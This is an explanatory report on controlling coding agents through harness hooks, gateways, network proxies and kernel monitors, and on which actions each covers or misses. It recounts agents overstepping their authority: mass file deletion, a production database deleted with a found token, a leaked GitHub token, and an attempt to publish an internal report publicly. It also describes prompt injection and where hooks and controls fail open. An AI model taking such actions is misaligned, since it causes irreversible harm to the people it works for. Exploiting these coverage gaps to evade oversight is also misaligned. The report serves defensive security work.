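# Securing coding agents at the network and runtime level without changing code or developers' workflows

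## What can a coding agent do on a developer's machine, and what needs guarding?

A coding agent is a language model that does software work by reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have reached millions of users. Companies that adopt these agents usually want a way to block certain actions, such as connecting to an unknown server or deleting a home directory. They can put that check inside the agent program, in the operating system, or on the network path out of the machine. The last two options appeal to companies with many developers because an administrator could in principle install the checks once, without changing anyone's code or workflow. Whether that works depends on what happens between a developer's request and its result.

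### From a prompt to a running process

The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its input, reads the reply and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is a structured message that specifies an action by naming a tool and its arguments. Claude Code and Codex are, strictly speaking, harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles one request. A developer asks it to add an architecture diagram to the project's README file. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current directory, and sends everything to the model. The model responds with a call to the shell tool to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle,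 which can include hundreds of tool calls for a single request, repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

Commands can start other programs. A test runner launches the project's code, and a package manager runs install scripts. These subprocesses normally inherit the permissions of the program that started them. The harness handles the command and the text it returns, but can observe little of what happens in between. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust project. If the project has a malicious dependency, the dependency's build script can read the developer's SSH key (which logs in to other machines) and alter the shell's configuration, while the output looks like a normal build.

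Some tool calls go instead to an MCP server. This is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to services such as Slack or a database. Bolin notes that Codex confines only the shell tool it provides, so MCP tools must provide their own guardrails.

Unless something restricts it, a coding agent runs under the developer's own account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a typical work machine, that includes access to source code, cloud credentials, SSH keys and tools already logged in to production systems. The harness has its own checks, but *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that these checks apply to individual tools, not to the whole process, so the shell can carry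 out a file write that the file tool has refused.

The usual way to narrow the account's authority is a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on what a process and its subprocesses can read, write or connect to. Codex starts with one on a developer's machine, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes its normal settings as no network access for commands and write access only to the workspace, meaning the project directory and temporary folders. In Claude Code, someone has to turn the sandbox on. An organisation that has configured nothing should therefore assume that at least some of its agents have the same access as their developers.

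### What goes wrong

The best collection of cases so far comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files across 13 harnesses between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The damage reached beyond the project directory in 42%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. People post the incidents that shock them, so these figures are useful for understanding the kinds of harm agents cause but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

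Destructive mistakes are the most common problem. In 130 of the 290 reports, the model chose a wrong action, such as deleting files that the developer had asked it to archive. In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had cleaned up a test environment containing folders that pointed to live files. The cleanup followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Agents can also cause damage beyond the developer's machine. In April the founder of PocketOS, a software start-up, said that a Cursor agent had found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete the company's production database in a single call that took nine seconds. The cloud provider later restored the data, according to Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*. Restricting the agent's access to local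 files would have prevented that call only if the restriction had also hidden the token.

Anthropic's internal log of such events includes deleted remote branches, an engineer's GitHub token uploaded to a compute cluster and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model was working on the user's problem but went further than the user had authorised.

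Attackers can also cause harm through prompt injection, by planting text in a web page, bug report, project file or MCP server's response that the model takes as an instruction. Li and colleagues point out that this weakness is hard to remove because the developer's request and the contents of a file reach the same model, which cannot tell them apart. Injection figures in only 21 of the 290 reports, but that is not very reassuring, because the cases that victims never noticed typically involved theft of credentials, and security researchers reported them.

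Secrets and source code can leak because an attacker asks for them or because the agent sends them somewhere unsuitable while trying to finish a task. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Developers can't take back a leaked key the way they can restore a deleted file from version control, so a control has to act before the data leaves.

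Coding agents routinely install libraries, and installation can run code from the package, so a malicious package can turn this routine task into an attack. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, reports that malicious packages remain extremely effective. A second model asked to review the agent's commands tends to allow installation because legitimate work also requires it.

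### Why permission prompts wear out

The traditional safeguard is for the harness to show the developer a command before it runs, so they can approve or refuse it. Most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For example, a developer who approves `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

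The number of prompts is also a problem, because people who see many of them stop reading them closely. Vendors and researchers call this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

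The 13.6% may be a poor estimate for real offices because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than employees would. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated replacement for prompts, which is another reason to distrust the figure. The artificial setting does not explain the decline over a session as easily, because it was just as artificial at the start. The decline also fits the finding by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?* that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, which they based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference.

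Many developers remove the prompts altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees had rules allowing every command beginning with "python", while others switched to a mode with no restrictions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Both companies now offer a model that reviews actions in place of the human, and current versions of Claude Code start in this mode. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But its decisions are still a model's judgement, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their own reviewer as a guarantee.

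### NVIDIA's list of controls

Hard limits don't depend on a person staying alert. In January 2026, the same NVIDIA team published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which lists three mandatory controls. The team wants the operating system to enforce them, because a check inside the agent program can inspect a tool call but can't monitor what a subprocess does once it takes over.

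- **Restrict network egress,** the traffic leaving the machine, to known-good destinations. Open egress lets an attacker carry off data or take remote control of the machine. One way to enforce the restriction is a proxy, a server that network requests pass through and that can refuse or record them, working from an allowlist of permitted destinations.
- **Block file writes outside the workspace.** Some files in a home directory run automatically whenever a terminal opens, so a line written there becomes code that executes later, beyond the sandbox.
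- **Block writes to the agent's configuration files,** including those inside the workspace. These files can define MCP servers and hooks (code that the harness runs at fixed points in its loop), which often run unconfined. A poisoned configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. NVIDIA would let people edit these files only by hand, with no approval button for the agent's changes.

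The team also recommends six further controls.

| Recommended control | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | Free reading exposes secrets, intellectual property and the layout of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Many products confine only shell commands, which leaves hooks and local MCP servers outside |
| Run the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of the operating system) | Most sandboxes share the host's kernel, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine |
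| Ask again every time an action would break isolation | One remembered approval can let a later attack through |
| Supply secrets per task, through a broker the agent cannot read directly | An attacker who steers the agent gets only the credentials for that task |
| Destroy and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Old environments accumulate secrets, code and useful tools |

Asking for approval every time risks approval fatigue, so NVIDIA recommends allowing ordinary work in advance to keep prompts rare. A larger gap is that the list targets prompt injection and leaves users to guard against inaccurate model output. An agent may freely read and write files in the workspace, except configuration files, so it could delete the wrong source files without breaking any of the three mandatory rules. Developers still need backups and version control to recover from such mistakes.

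### What "infrastructure-level" and "no changes" mean

An enforcement point is where something checks an action and can refuse it. From here on, an infrastructure-level control is one whose enforcement point is outside the harness and beyond the reach of the model's output. That point can be in the operating system, on the network path, or at the edge of a separate machine or container. Written instructions to the model and hooks don't qualify. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a borderline case because the harness switches it on, but the operating system refuses actions and a proxy outside the sandbox filters connections (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025).

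When a control breaks, it can either fail open, which lets actions proceed, or fail closed, which blocks them. Codex's automated reviewer fails closed, so an action does not run if its review crashes or times out. The choice matters more for a proxy that carries all of a company's agent traffic, because failing closed stops everyone's work and failing open removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing.

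"No changes" can mean that the company's own repositories and build files stay as they are. It can also mean that the agent program runs as the vendor ships it, with no added hooks or plugins, or that the commands developers type, such as `claude`, `git push` and `npm install`, work as before. A product may meet one of these conditions but not another. OpenAI's example of running Codex in a container leaves the agent program unmodified and keeps the `codex` command, but it adds a configuration folder to the repository and has the developer reopen the project inside the container.

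Friction is the extra setup, prompts, failures or delay that a control causes developers, and much of it can be counted:

- **Interruptions.** In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 left the sandbox and would each have stopped for a human under manual approval.
- **False blocks,** the share of harmless actions that a control refuses.
- **Failed work.** Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors.
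- **Delay and money,** including the extra model calls that an automated reviewer makes.
- **Overrides,** the occasions on which a developer approves an exception or turns the control off.
- **Upkeep,** such as installation steps per machine and requests to extend an allowlist.

Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but this figure measures only how often developers are interrupted. A control that never interrupts anyone may still break builds, and session logs don't record the hours administrators spend on an allowlist.

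## Where can a control sit, and what does it see from there?

A company can check a tool call at four places between the model's reply and the action that results.

- **The harness** holds the model's request in structured form before anything runs. Built-in permission rules, hooks and policy engines loaded into the agent program all work here.
- **A gateway** is a proxy that understands model requests or tool calls, not only network addresses. A model gateway sits between the harness and the provider of the model, and a tool gateway sits between the harness and its MCP servers.
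- **The network exit** is where traffic leaves the machine or container, usually through a proxy.
- **The operating-system kernel** opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for every other program on the machine. Programs request these operations through system calls, and a control can inspect a system call before the kernel acts on it.

A control's position determines which actions it can check and how much information is available about each one. Controls that cover more actions usually have less information about each.

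### A log upload at each enforcement point

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests. The model calls the shell tool with the command `./run_tests.sh`. The script runs the tests and then uploads `test.log` to a file-sharing site over an encrypted connection. The log contains a database password.

Suppose a coding agent runs a test script that also uploads a file. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a Claude Code hook that runs before the script receives the tool's name, the command and details of the session. None of this shows that the script will upload anything. The hook could read the script, but it would then have to work out what the script and every program it launches will do. It can deny the call, which also stops the tests. It can also change the command, but the upload is inside the script. Another hook can run afterwards and receive whatever the script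 printed, but that may not include the upload, and the file has already left.

A model gateway handles the text that passes between the harness and the model: the developer's request, the model's tool call and the output that the harness sends back. Anthropic says companies use these gateways for audit logs, budgets and central control of API keys. The gateway therefore has a good record of why the script ran, but none of the upload, which goes straight from the script to the file-sharing site. According to Anthropic, the safety check that Claude Code runs on a web address before fetching a page also bypasses the gateway and contacts Anthropic's servers directly. A tool gateway would record nothing, since the upload involves no MCP server.

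The network exit is the first place where the upload appears as a separate event. GitHub's firewall for coding agents runs the agent in a container and sends its traffic through a proxy called Squid. GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that the firewall's rules also cover programs the agent starts, including local MCP servers. Without decrypting the traffic, Squid reads only the domain name, which the script's connection request carries unencrypted. The log shows the file-sharing site's domain and port. Squid's *Customizable Log Formats* describes a standard format that also includes the time, duration, status and a byte count. From this log, an administrator would know that something contacted the site, but not which file it sent or which tool call led to the upload.

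The proxy refuses the connection if the site isn't on the allowlist, and the tests can still run. But if the site is allowed, the upload goes through. Docker warns in the documentation for its agent sandboxes that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including content that other users control.

If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can also see the full web address and headers of each request. A company could then allow uploads to its own area of a site and block the rest. Seeing the contents of an uploaded file takes a further step, because GitHub's firewall does not log request bodies by default. *SSL Bump*, GitHub's guide to this decryption feature, lists "running untrusted code or AI agents" among the uses it is not appropriate for. It also warns that anyone who obtains the proxy's private key could impersonate any encrypted website until the key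 expires, which takes at most a day.

At the kernel, a monitor can record that the harness started a shell, the shell started the script, the script opened `test.log`, and a process connected to an outside address and sent data. This is the only record in the example that connects the file with the upload, but it doesn't prove that the data came from the file, and it contains neither the password nor the developer's request. Tetragon is an open-source monitoring tool for Linux. Its *Network observability* shows that, for a simple web request, the tool logs the program's path and command line, the IP addresses and ports at both ends, and the sending of data. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes how the kernel can also refuse an operation, either by returning an error instead of carrying it out or by killing the process.

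No single control point has all the facts needed to decide whether to block this upload. The harness and the model gateway have the request, the proxy has the destination, and the kernel has the file. The upload may be routine if the site is the company's usual service for test reports.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

The upload bypassed the hook because it took a route that no hook covers. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to list every route from a model's decision to its effect, and to measure which routes each kind of control covers. They found 15 of these "action paths" and sorted them into nine families. They drew up the list in discussion with two language models, and it is not guaranteed to be complete.

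The first of the eight designs is a bare harness with no control. The next three place a tool gateway in front of the harness. The simplest gateway handles only MCP calls sent over HTTP, a stricter version also blocks direct network access, and the strictest also routes local MCP servers through the gateway. Three more designs put the check inside the harness. One uses the harness's own permission system, another combines that system with a gateway, and the third loads a policy engine into the agent's process. The eighth design works in the kernel.

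An action is *checked* if its route crosses an enforcement point. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy blocks the route, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections. It is *bypassed* if it is neither checked nor prevented and takes effect. "Checked" means only that the control could allow or block the action, so a badly written policy can still let through an action that should be blocked.

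The table gives the outcomes Toyoda and colleagues derived by analysis. The three designs inside the harness share a column because they have the same outcomes, and "depends" means the outcome depends on how a company sets up the system. In the bare harness, the outcome for every action is "bypassed".

| Family | Action path | Gateway for HTTP tool calls | Gateway, direct network blocked | Gateway for all tool calls, direct network blocked | Harness checks | Kernel |
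|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process | Tool that changes only the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| In-process | File or network operation by the harness itself | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Spawned processes | Command that finishes within the tool call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Spawned processes | Process that keeps running after the tool call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
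| Network egress | Direct connection to another machine | bypassed | prevented | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Network egress | Connection through a helper program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Remote tool call | MCP call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool call | MCP call over standard input and output | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
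| Local tool call | MCP call over another local channel | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Nested tool call | Tool that itself calls an MCP server | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation | Work handed to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Deferred execution | Job handed to a scheduler or background service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
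| Outside tool calls | Harness acts on model output without a tool call | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Outside tool calls | MCP request other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Outside tool calls | Request from an MCP server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

The simplest gateway is certain to check one of the 15 paths, the harness checks five, and the kernel checks 13. In the log-upload example, the script is a command that finishes within the tool call, so the harness checks it. The upload is a direct connection, which only a network block or the kernel can stop.

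Five paths bypass every design except the kernel, but this result doesn't fully apply to every product. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as an example of the harness's own file operations. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, all three trigger a hook before they run, so a hook can refuse them. The table therefore understates what harness checks can cover in Claude Code.

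The kernel column applies only if the control watches every relevant process. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool, as Anthropic notes. A company that relies on operating-system limits therefore needs to know which processes those limits cover.

### What the runs measured

The guardscope software tests these predictions in two stages. It first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths the control can check, then runs 15 fixed actions through a real harness and observes the result. The runs don't involve a model, so every run contains the same actions.

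Before each measurement, the software issues an action that the policy must refuse and waits for the refusal to appear in the control's log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would look like one that missed everything. A separate sensor, Tracee, records what the kernel did, and the software compares this record with the control's log. If the log shows a refusal, the software accepts it only if the kernel's record contains no trace of that action. This check makes the method useful for testing vendors' statements about coverage.

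Seven of the 15 actions were calls to MCP servers. The other eight were file writes, process starts, access to credentials and direct network connections. The runs used two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, and existing controls such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which served as the main gateway.

| Design | What happened to the 15 actions |
|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | Checked only the HTTP tool calls |
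| Gateway, direct network blocked | The same, and the network block stopped both direct connections |
| Gateway for all tool calls, direct network blocked | Checked all seven tool calls, and the network block stopped both direct connections |
| Harness checks, with or without a gateway | Checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | Checked seven of the other eight actions, refusing one, and none of the tool calls |

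In the derived table, a control in the kernel could cover 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane, a research system that enforces rules there, checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed every tool call and one network transmission because it doesn't monitor the system calls involved. A product that runs in the kernel therefore doesn't necessarily have broad coverage, and buyers also need to ask which operations it monitors.

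The harness checks and ActPlane missed almost entirely different actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues did not run the two together, but they recommend this kind of combination. They also conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds detail without adding coverage. This is true of the design they tested, where permission checks with a gateway cover the same paths as permission checks alone, but not in general. Their own table implies that harness checks combined with a network block would cover both shell commands and direct connections, and neither covers both alone.

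These runs exercised only four of the 15 paths: the harness's own operations, direct connections, and MCP calls over HTTP and over standard input and output. The outcomes for the other 11 come from analysis, including those for the ordinary shell command, which is probably the most important path for a coding agent. Starting a process in the test seems to count as an operation by the harness itself, which would explain why process starts bypassed harness checks that, according to the derived table, should cover shell commands.

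The simplest gateway was the only design that ran on both Pi and OpenClaw, and its counts were the same on each. Toyoda and colleagues classified Claude Code's permission system from its documentation, without running it. They did not test the controls against attacks or measure how often they made the right decision, so the study is good evidence of where controls sit but provides little evidence of how much harm they prevent.

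Toyoda and colleagues also sorted several dozen existing systems into the eight designs, relying mostly on their documentation and source code. Gateways formed the largest group, and kernel controls were rare. So a company shopping for agent security is most likely to find products that cover few paths. A tool gateway bought as the only control would miss the log upload.

### Coverage against meaning

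Gateways are popular partly because their records are easy to use. When an agent reads a file through an MCP server, the gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the file's path. The kernel records that a process opened a file at that path and which process started it, but not the name of the tool or session. Its records also include programs unrelated to the agent. However, the kernel can observe nearly every action, while a gateway receives only the few that pass through it.

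*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces this difficulty to a "semantic gap" between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. Conventional software narrows the gap with layers. For example, the kernel limits which files a browser can write, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. An agent turns a broad instruction into low-level commands without such layers. A rule such as "never send customer data outside the company" has no direct equivalent in system calls, because the kernel has no information about which data belongs to customers.

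*AgentKernel* (2026) points out that each side of the trade-off leads to its own kind of error. Inspecting a tool's arguments misses the programs that the tool then starts. A system-call check would catch those programs, but at the kernel level, a file write that serves the developer's request looks the same as one caused by text that an attacker planted.

Several research systems try to join the two kinds of record. *AgentSight* (2025) captures an agent's model traffic and system calls using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentLoupe* (2026) reads model messages inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption, and labels each exchange and the system calls that follow it with the same number. An investigator could use that number to trace the log upload back to the developer's prompt. *AgentLoupe* needs no proxy or new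 certificate, but it has to attach to the right function in each agent program. It only observes, so it would help explain the leak but would not stop it.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) goes further by pausing system calls before the kernel executes them. A fixed profile handles routine requests, and a language model uses the task and the tool call to decide whether each remaining operation is necessary and safe. In the example, the system could let the tests run and refuse only the upload. But decisions on non-routine requests again depend on a model's judgement, with the same risk of error as the automated reviewers that now replace permission prompts.

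AgentKernel makes the judgement before the tool starts. It evaluates the agent's purpose and the origin of its inputs, produces an allowlist, and installs that list in the kernel. AgentKernel claims that a malicious tool then can't exceed the list. If the evaluation was wrong, however, the kernel will enforce the wrong list just as reliably. The kernel can guarantee that a decision holds for every subprocess, but the quality of the decision still depends on information from the layers above the kernel.

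A company that installs conventional controls must either give up some of this information or combine several placements. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, for example, describes permission rules and the sandbox as complementary layers. The placements compare as follows.

| Placement | What it sees | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hook or permission check in the harness | Tool name, arguments and session before the call; output afterwards | A whole tool call, before it starts |
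| Model gateway | Prompts, model replies and the tool output sent back to the model | A request to the model, or the reply |
| Tool gateway | Full content of the tool calls routed through it | A single MCP call |
| Proxy without decryption | Domain, port, time and amount of traffic | A connection to a domain |
| Proxy with decryption | Full web addresses and headers; contents if an administrator turns this on | A request to a particular address on a site |
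| Kernel | Programs started, files opened and network addresses contacted, wherever the control monitors them | A single file access, program start or connection |

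## What do client-side hooks do well, and where do they stop?

Hooks are the quickest of these controls to try because Claude Code and Codex already support them and a developer can add one by editing a settings file. However, a hook works only if the harness calls it and someone keeps its script working.

### One tool call, step by step

Claude Code can run hooks at more than 30 points in a session. The most important one for enforcement is `PreToolUse`, which runs after the model writes a tool call and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a settings entry with three parts: the event, a "matcher" that selects tools by name, and a handler. The handler is usually a shell command but can also be a web service, an MCP tool or a second model.

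Suppose the model tries to delete a remote branch, one of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log. Claude Code starts the hook's script and passes it a message like this one, shortened here:

```json
{
  "session_id": "s-4821",
  "cwd": "/home/dana/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "git push origin --delete old-login" }
}
```

The full message also identifies the developer's prompt, the file that holds the conversation and, where relevant, the sub-agent that made the call. A script that refuses such deletions can be very short:

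```bash
#!/bin/bash
cmd=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
if [[ "$cmd" == *"git push"*"--delete"* ]]; then
  echo "Only a person may delete remote branches. Leave it in place." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The script extracts the command with `jq`, a program for reading JSON, and looks for the forbidden text. If it finds a match, it writes a reason and exits with code 2, which makes Claude Code refuse the call. Claude Code gives the model that reason as the tool's error message, and the model can try something else. For any other command, the script exits with code 0, and the command must still pass the normal permission checks.

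For more options, a script can exit with code 0 and print a decision as JSON. It can allow the call, deny it, ask the developer or change the arguments. When several hooks return different decisions, Anthropic's agent applies the strictest one. A hook that allows a call skips the usual prompt but can't override a deny rule in the settings.

### When the hook itself fails

By default, most hook failures let the call continue to the normal permission checks. Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, an administrator can make a shell-command or web-service hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`.

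| Fault | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The script is missing or can't start | Call continues | Call refused |
| The script crashes before returning a decision | Call continues | Call refused |
| The script exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default | Call continues | Call refused |
| The hook's web service is unreachable or returns an error | Call continues | Call refused |
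| The script prints malformed JSON | Call continues | Call refused |
| Other text precedes the JSON, so Claude Code treats everything as plain text | Call continues, with no error shown | Call continues |

A script that hangs can therefore hold up the agent for ten minutes and then let the action through. A script can also detect a violation but fail to stop it if it exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure. Claude Code normally treats that code as an error in the hook and carries on.

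The setting also can't protect against a script that mishandles its own errors. Anthropic publishes an example that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole directories, and tells readers to install `jq` first. Without `jq`, the script would read the command as empty, find nothing dangerous and exit with code 0, which Claude Code would count as success. The `|| exit 2` in the script above prevents this.

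The default can even differ between machines. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that many developers install, some hooks block the call when they fail. Installing Git Bash can make the same hook fail open. A company should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly and test each hook with a broken script as well as a forbidden command.

### The advantages of being inside the harness

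A hook receives the exact tool name and arguments as structured data. For Claude Code's file tools, the harness first converts relative paths to absolute ones, so a rule protecting a folder doesn't have to cover every way of writing its path. For an MCP call, recent versions also report where the server's definition came from, which is a safer basis for trust than the server's name. Hooks get this information without a proxy decrypting traffic or a developer's machine having to trust a new certificate.

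A company investigating a refusal can match it to the request that led to it, because the prompt's identifier appears in both the session details and Claude Code's activity logs. Hooks from settings files also run when a sub-agent calls a tool.

Anthropic's `PreToolUse` hooks run before any permission-mode check, so developers can't get around a hook's refusal by switching modes, even to one that turns off permission prompts. The one exception is that an extension called a mod can approve a call that a hook refused, but only if the machine has no managed settings and the developer isn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

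The biggest practical advantage of hooks may be that they can return a message explaining a refusal and what the model should do differently. When a proxy refuses a connection, the model may receive only a network error and waste several attempts trying to work around it.

### YUL: a hook that checks dependencies

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on software dependencies, the outside packages that a project uses. Coding agents often take old version numbers from their training data, and old versions can contain vulnerabilities fixed in later releases. YUL checks both edits to the files that list dependencies and commands that install a particular version. It looks up each package in its public registry, rejects outdated or nonexistent ones and, where possible, gives the model the correct version. The agent then tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt.

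The researchers wrote 60 tasks across six package ecosystems and ran each one three times with and without YUL. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These results exclude runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
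|---|---|---|
| Outdated version, without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| Outdated version on a first attempt, with YUL | 42 of 144 runs | 54 of 148 runs |
| Of those, corrected to the latest release | 39 (93%) | 52 (96%) |

Much of the success came from tasks involving GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs from files in a repository. These files have no install command to look up the current version, and without YUL both agents wrote an outdated version every time. Outside GitHub Actions, Opus had only 13 outdated runs with YUL and corrected ten of them, so the 93% depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

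Of the five uncorrected runs, two Opus runs used an unusual part of a file that YUL doesn't read, and a third chose an old version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's advice as untrustworthy. It treated the advice as possible prompt injection in 11 runs altogether, usually because YUL recommended releases newer than the model's training data. Claude Code labels such messages as hook feedback and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an unexplained tool error, which looks much more like an attack. A hook's explanation is therefore useful only if the harness makes its origin clear.

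YUL missed two outdated dependencies in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, although they describe it as a guarantee against them. The experiment measured version numbers, which don't show whether the finished projects worked. YUL also doesn't check whether a package is malicious, so it would accept a harmful release that an attacker had just published as the latest version. An earlier hook by Bagmar and Saraf comes closer to addressing this risk by refusing install commands that name misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. According to Sharma and colleagues, it caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios.

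### What hooks miss

The main limit, as the log upload showed, is that a hook checks the command that starts a script but not what the script does afterwards. Rules about files have the same limit, because a hook attached to Claude Code's editing tools doesn't run when a shell command changes a file. Anthropic suggests scanning the project at the end of each turn or running a hook when a particular file changes, but these can only reveal an unwanted change after it has happened.

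Some actions involve no tool call. When a developer mentions a file in a prompt with the `@` symbol, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents directly, so no `PreToolUse` hook runs. Anthropic offers a permission rule for files that must stay out of prompts. It also recommends permission rules over hooks for hard limits on commands, because the filter that decides whether a hook applies to a shell command is best-effort.

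Each harness also has its own rules for hooks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of 11 coding agents, found that Codex's names for hook events are almost identical to Claude Code's. Their behaviour can still differ. In Claude Code, a hook can return "ask" to have the developer decide. OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, states that Codex doesn't support this response before a tool call. Codex marks the hook as failed and continues with the call, so a script copied from Claude Code to Codex could let the call run without the developer's approval.

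The same guide calls the pre-tool hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". At that time, Codex intercepted only simple shell calls, and the model could often do the same work through another tool.

Updates change both what hooks cover and how they run. Codex's file edits triggered no hooks until version 0.124 in April 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*), so a file-edit hook that a company installed before then would never have run. In May, Codex skipped any hook marked to run in the background. Since version 0.148.0 in August, it starts these hooks and continues without waiting for them, so they can record an action but can't delay it (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*).

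Similarly, Claude Code's hooks for its Bash tool did not cover commands started through a separate monitoring tool until version 2.1.314. On Windows, Claude Code often runs commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only Bash may never run there. A company therefore has to test its hooks on each operating system and after updates.

Finally, developers can remove or disable hooks in their own settings. Managed settings prevent this for hooks that an administrator supplies, and both products let the administrator block all others. Codex also prompts developers to review any unmanaged hook before it first runs and again if its definition changes. Managed settings protect a hook's entry but not the script it points to. If the developer's account can edit that script, the agent normally can too, so the script needs to be in a folder that only administrators can change.

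### The case for tools on the developer's machine

Companies that sell security software for endpoints, such as laptops and workstations, argue that network tools act too late. A March 2026 walkthrough in The Hacker News makes this case for Ceros, a Beyond Identity product that runs alongside Claude Code. According to the walkthrough, by the time a network monitor flags unusual traffic, the agent has already read the file, run the command and moved the data.

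This argument holds for local damage. No proxy could have stopped the test-environment cleanup that deleted a developer's working files, because the deletion didn't need a network connection. The point about moving data applies to tools that only monitor traffic, but not to a proxy that refuses the connection before the data leaves.

The argument also supports operating-system sandboxes at least as well as it supports Ceros. According to the walkthrough, Ceros's policies check which tool the agent calls and with what arguments, which is much the same information a hook receives. Running on the developer's machine doesn't by itself let a product control what a script does after it starts.

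The main objection to endpoint tools is that someone has to install and maintain them on every machine. Beyond Identity advertises a setup that takes two commands and 30 seconds and leaves Claude Code working as before. But the developer also has to enter an emailed code, and the second command is `ceros claude` instead of `claude`. Administrators can make enrolment start automatically when a developer opens Claude Code, but the software still has to be installed on each computer.

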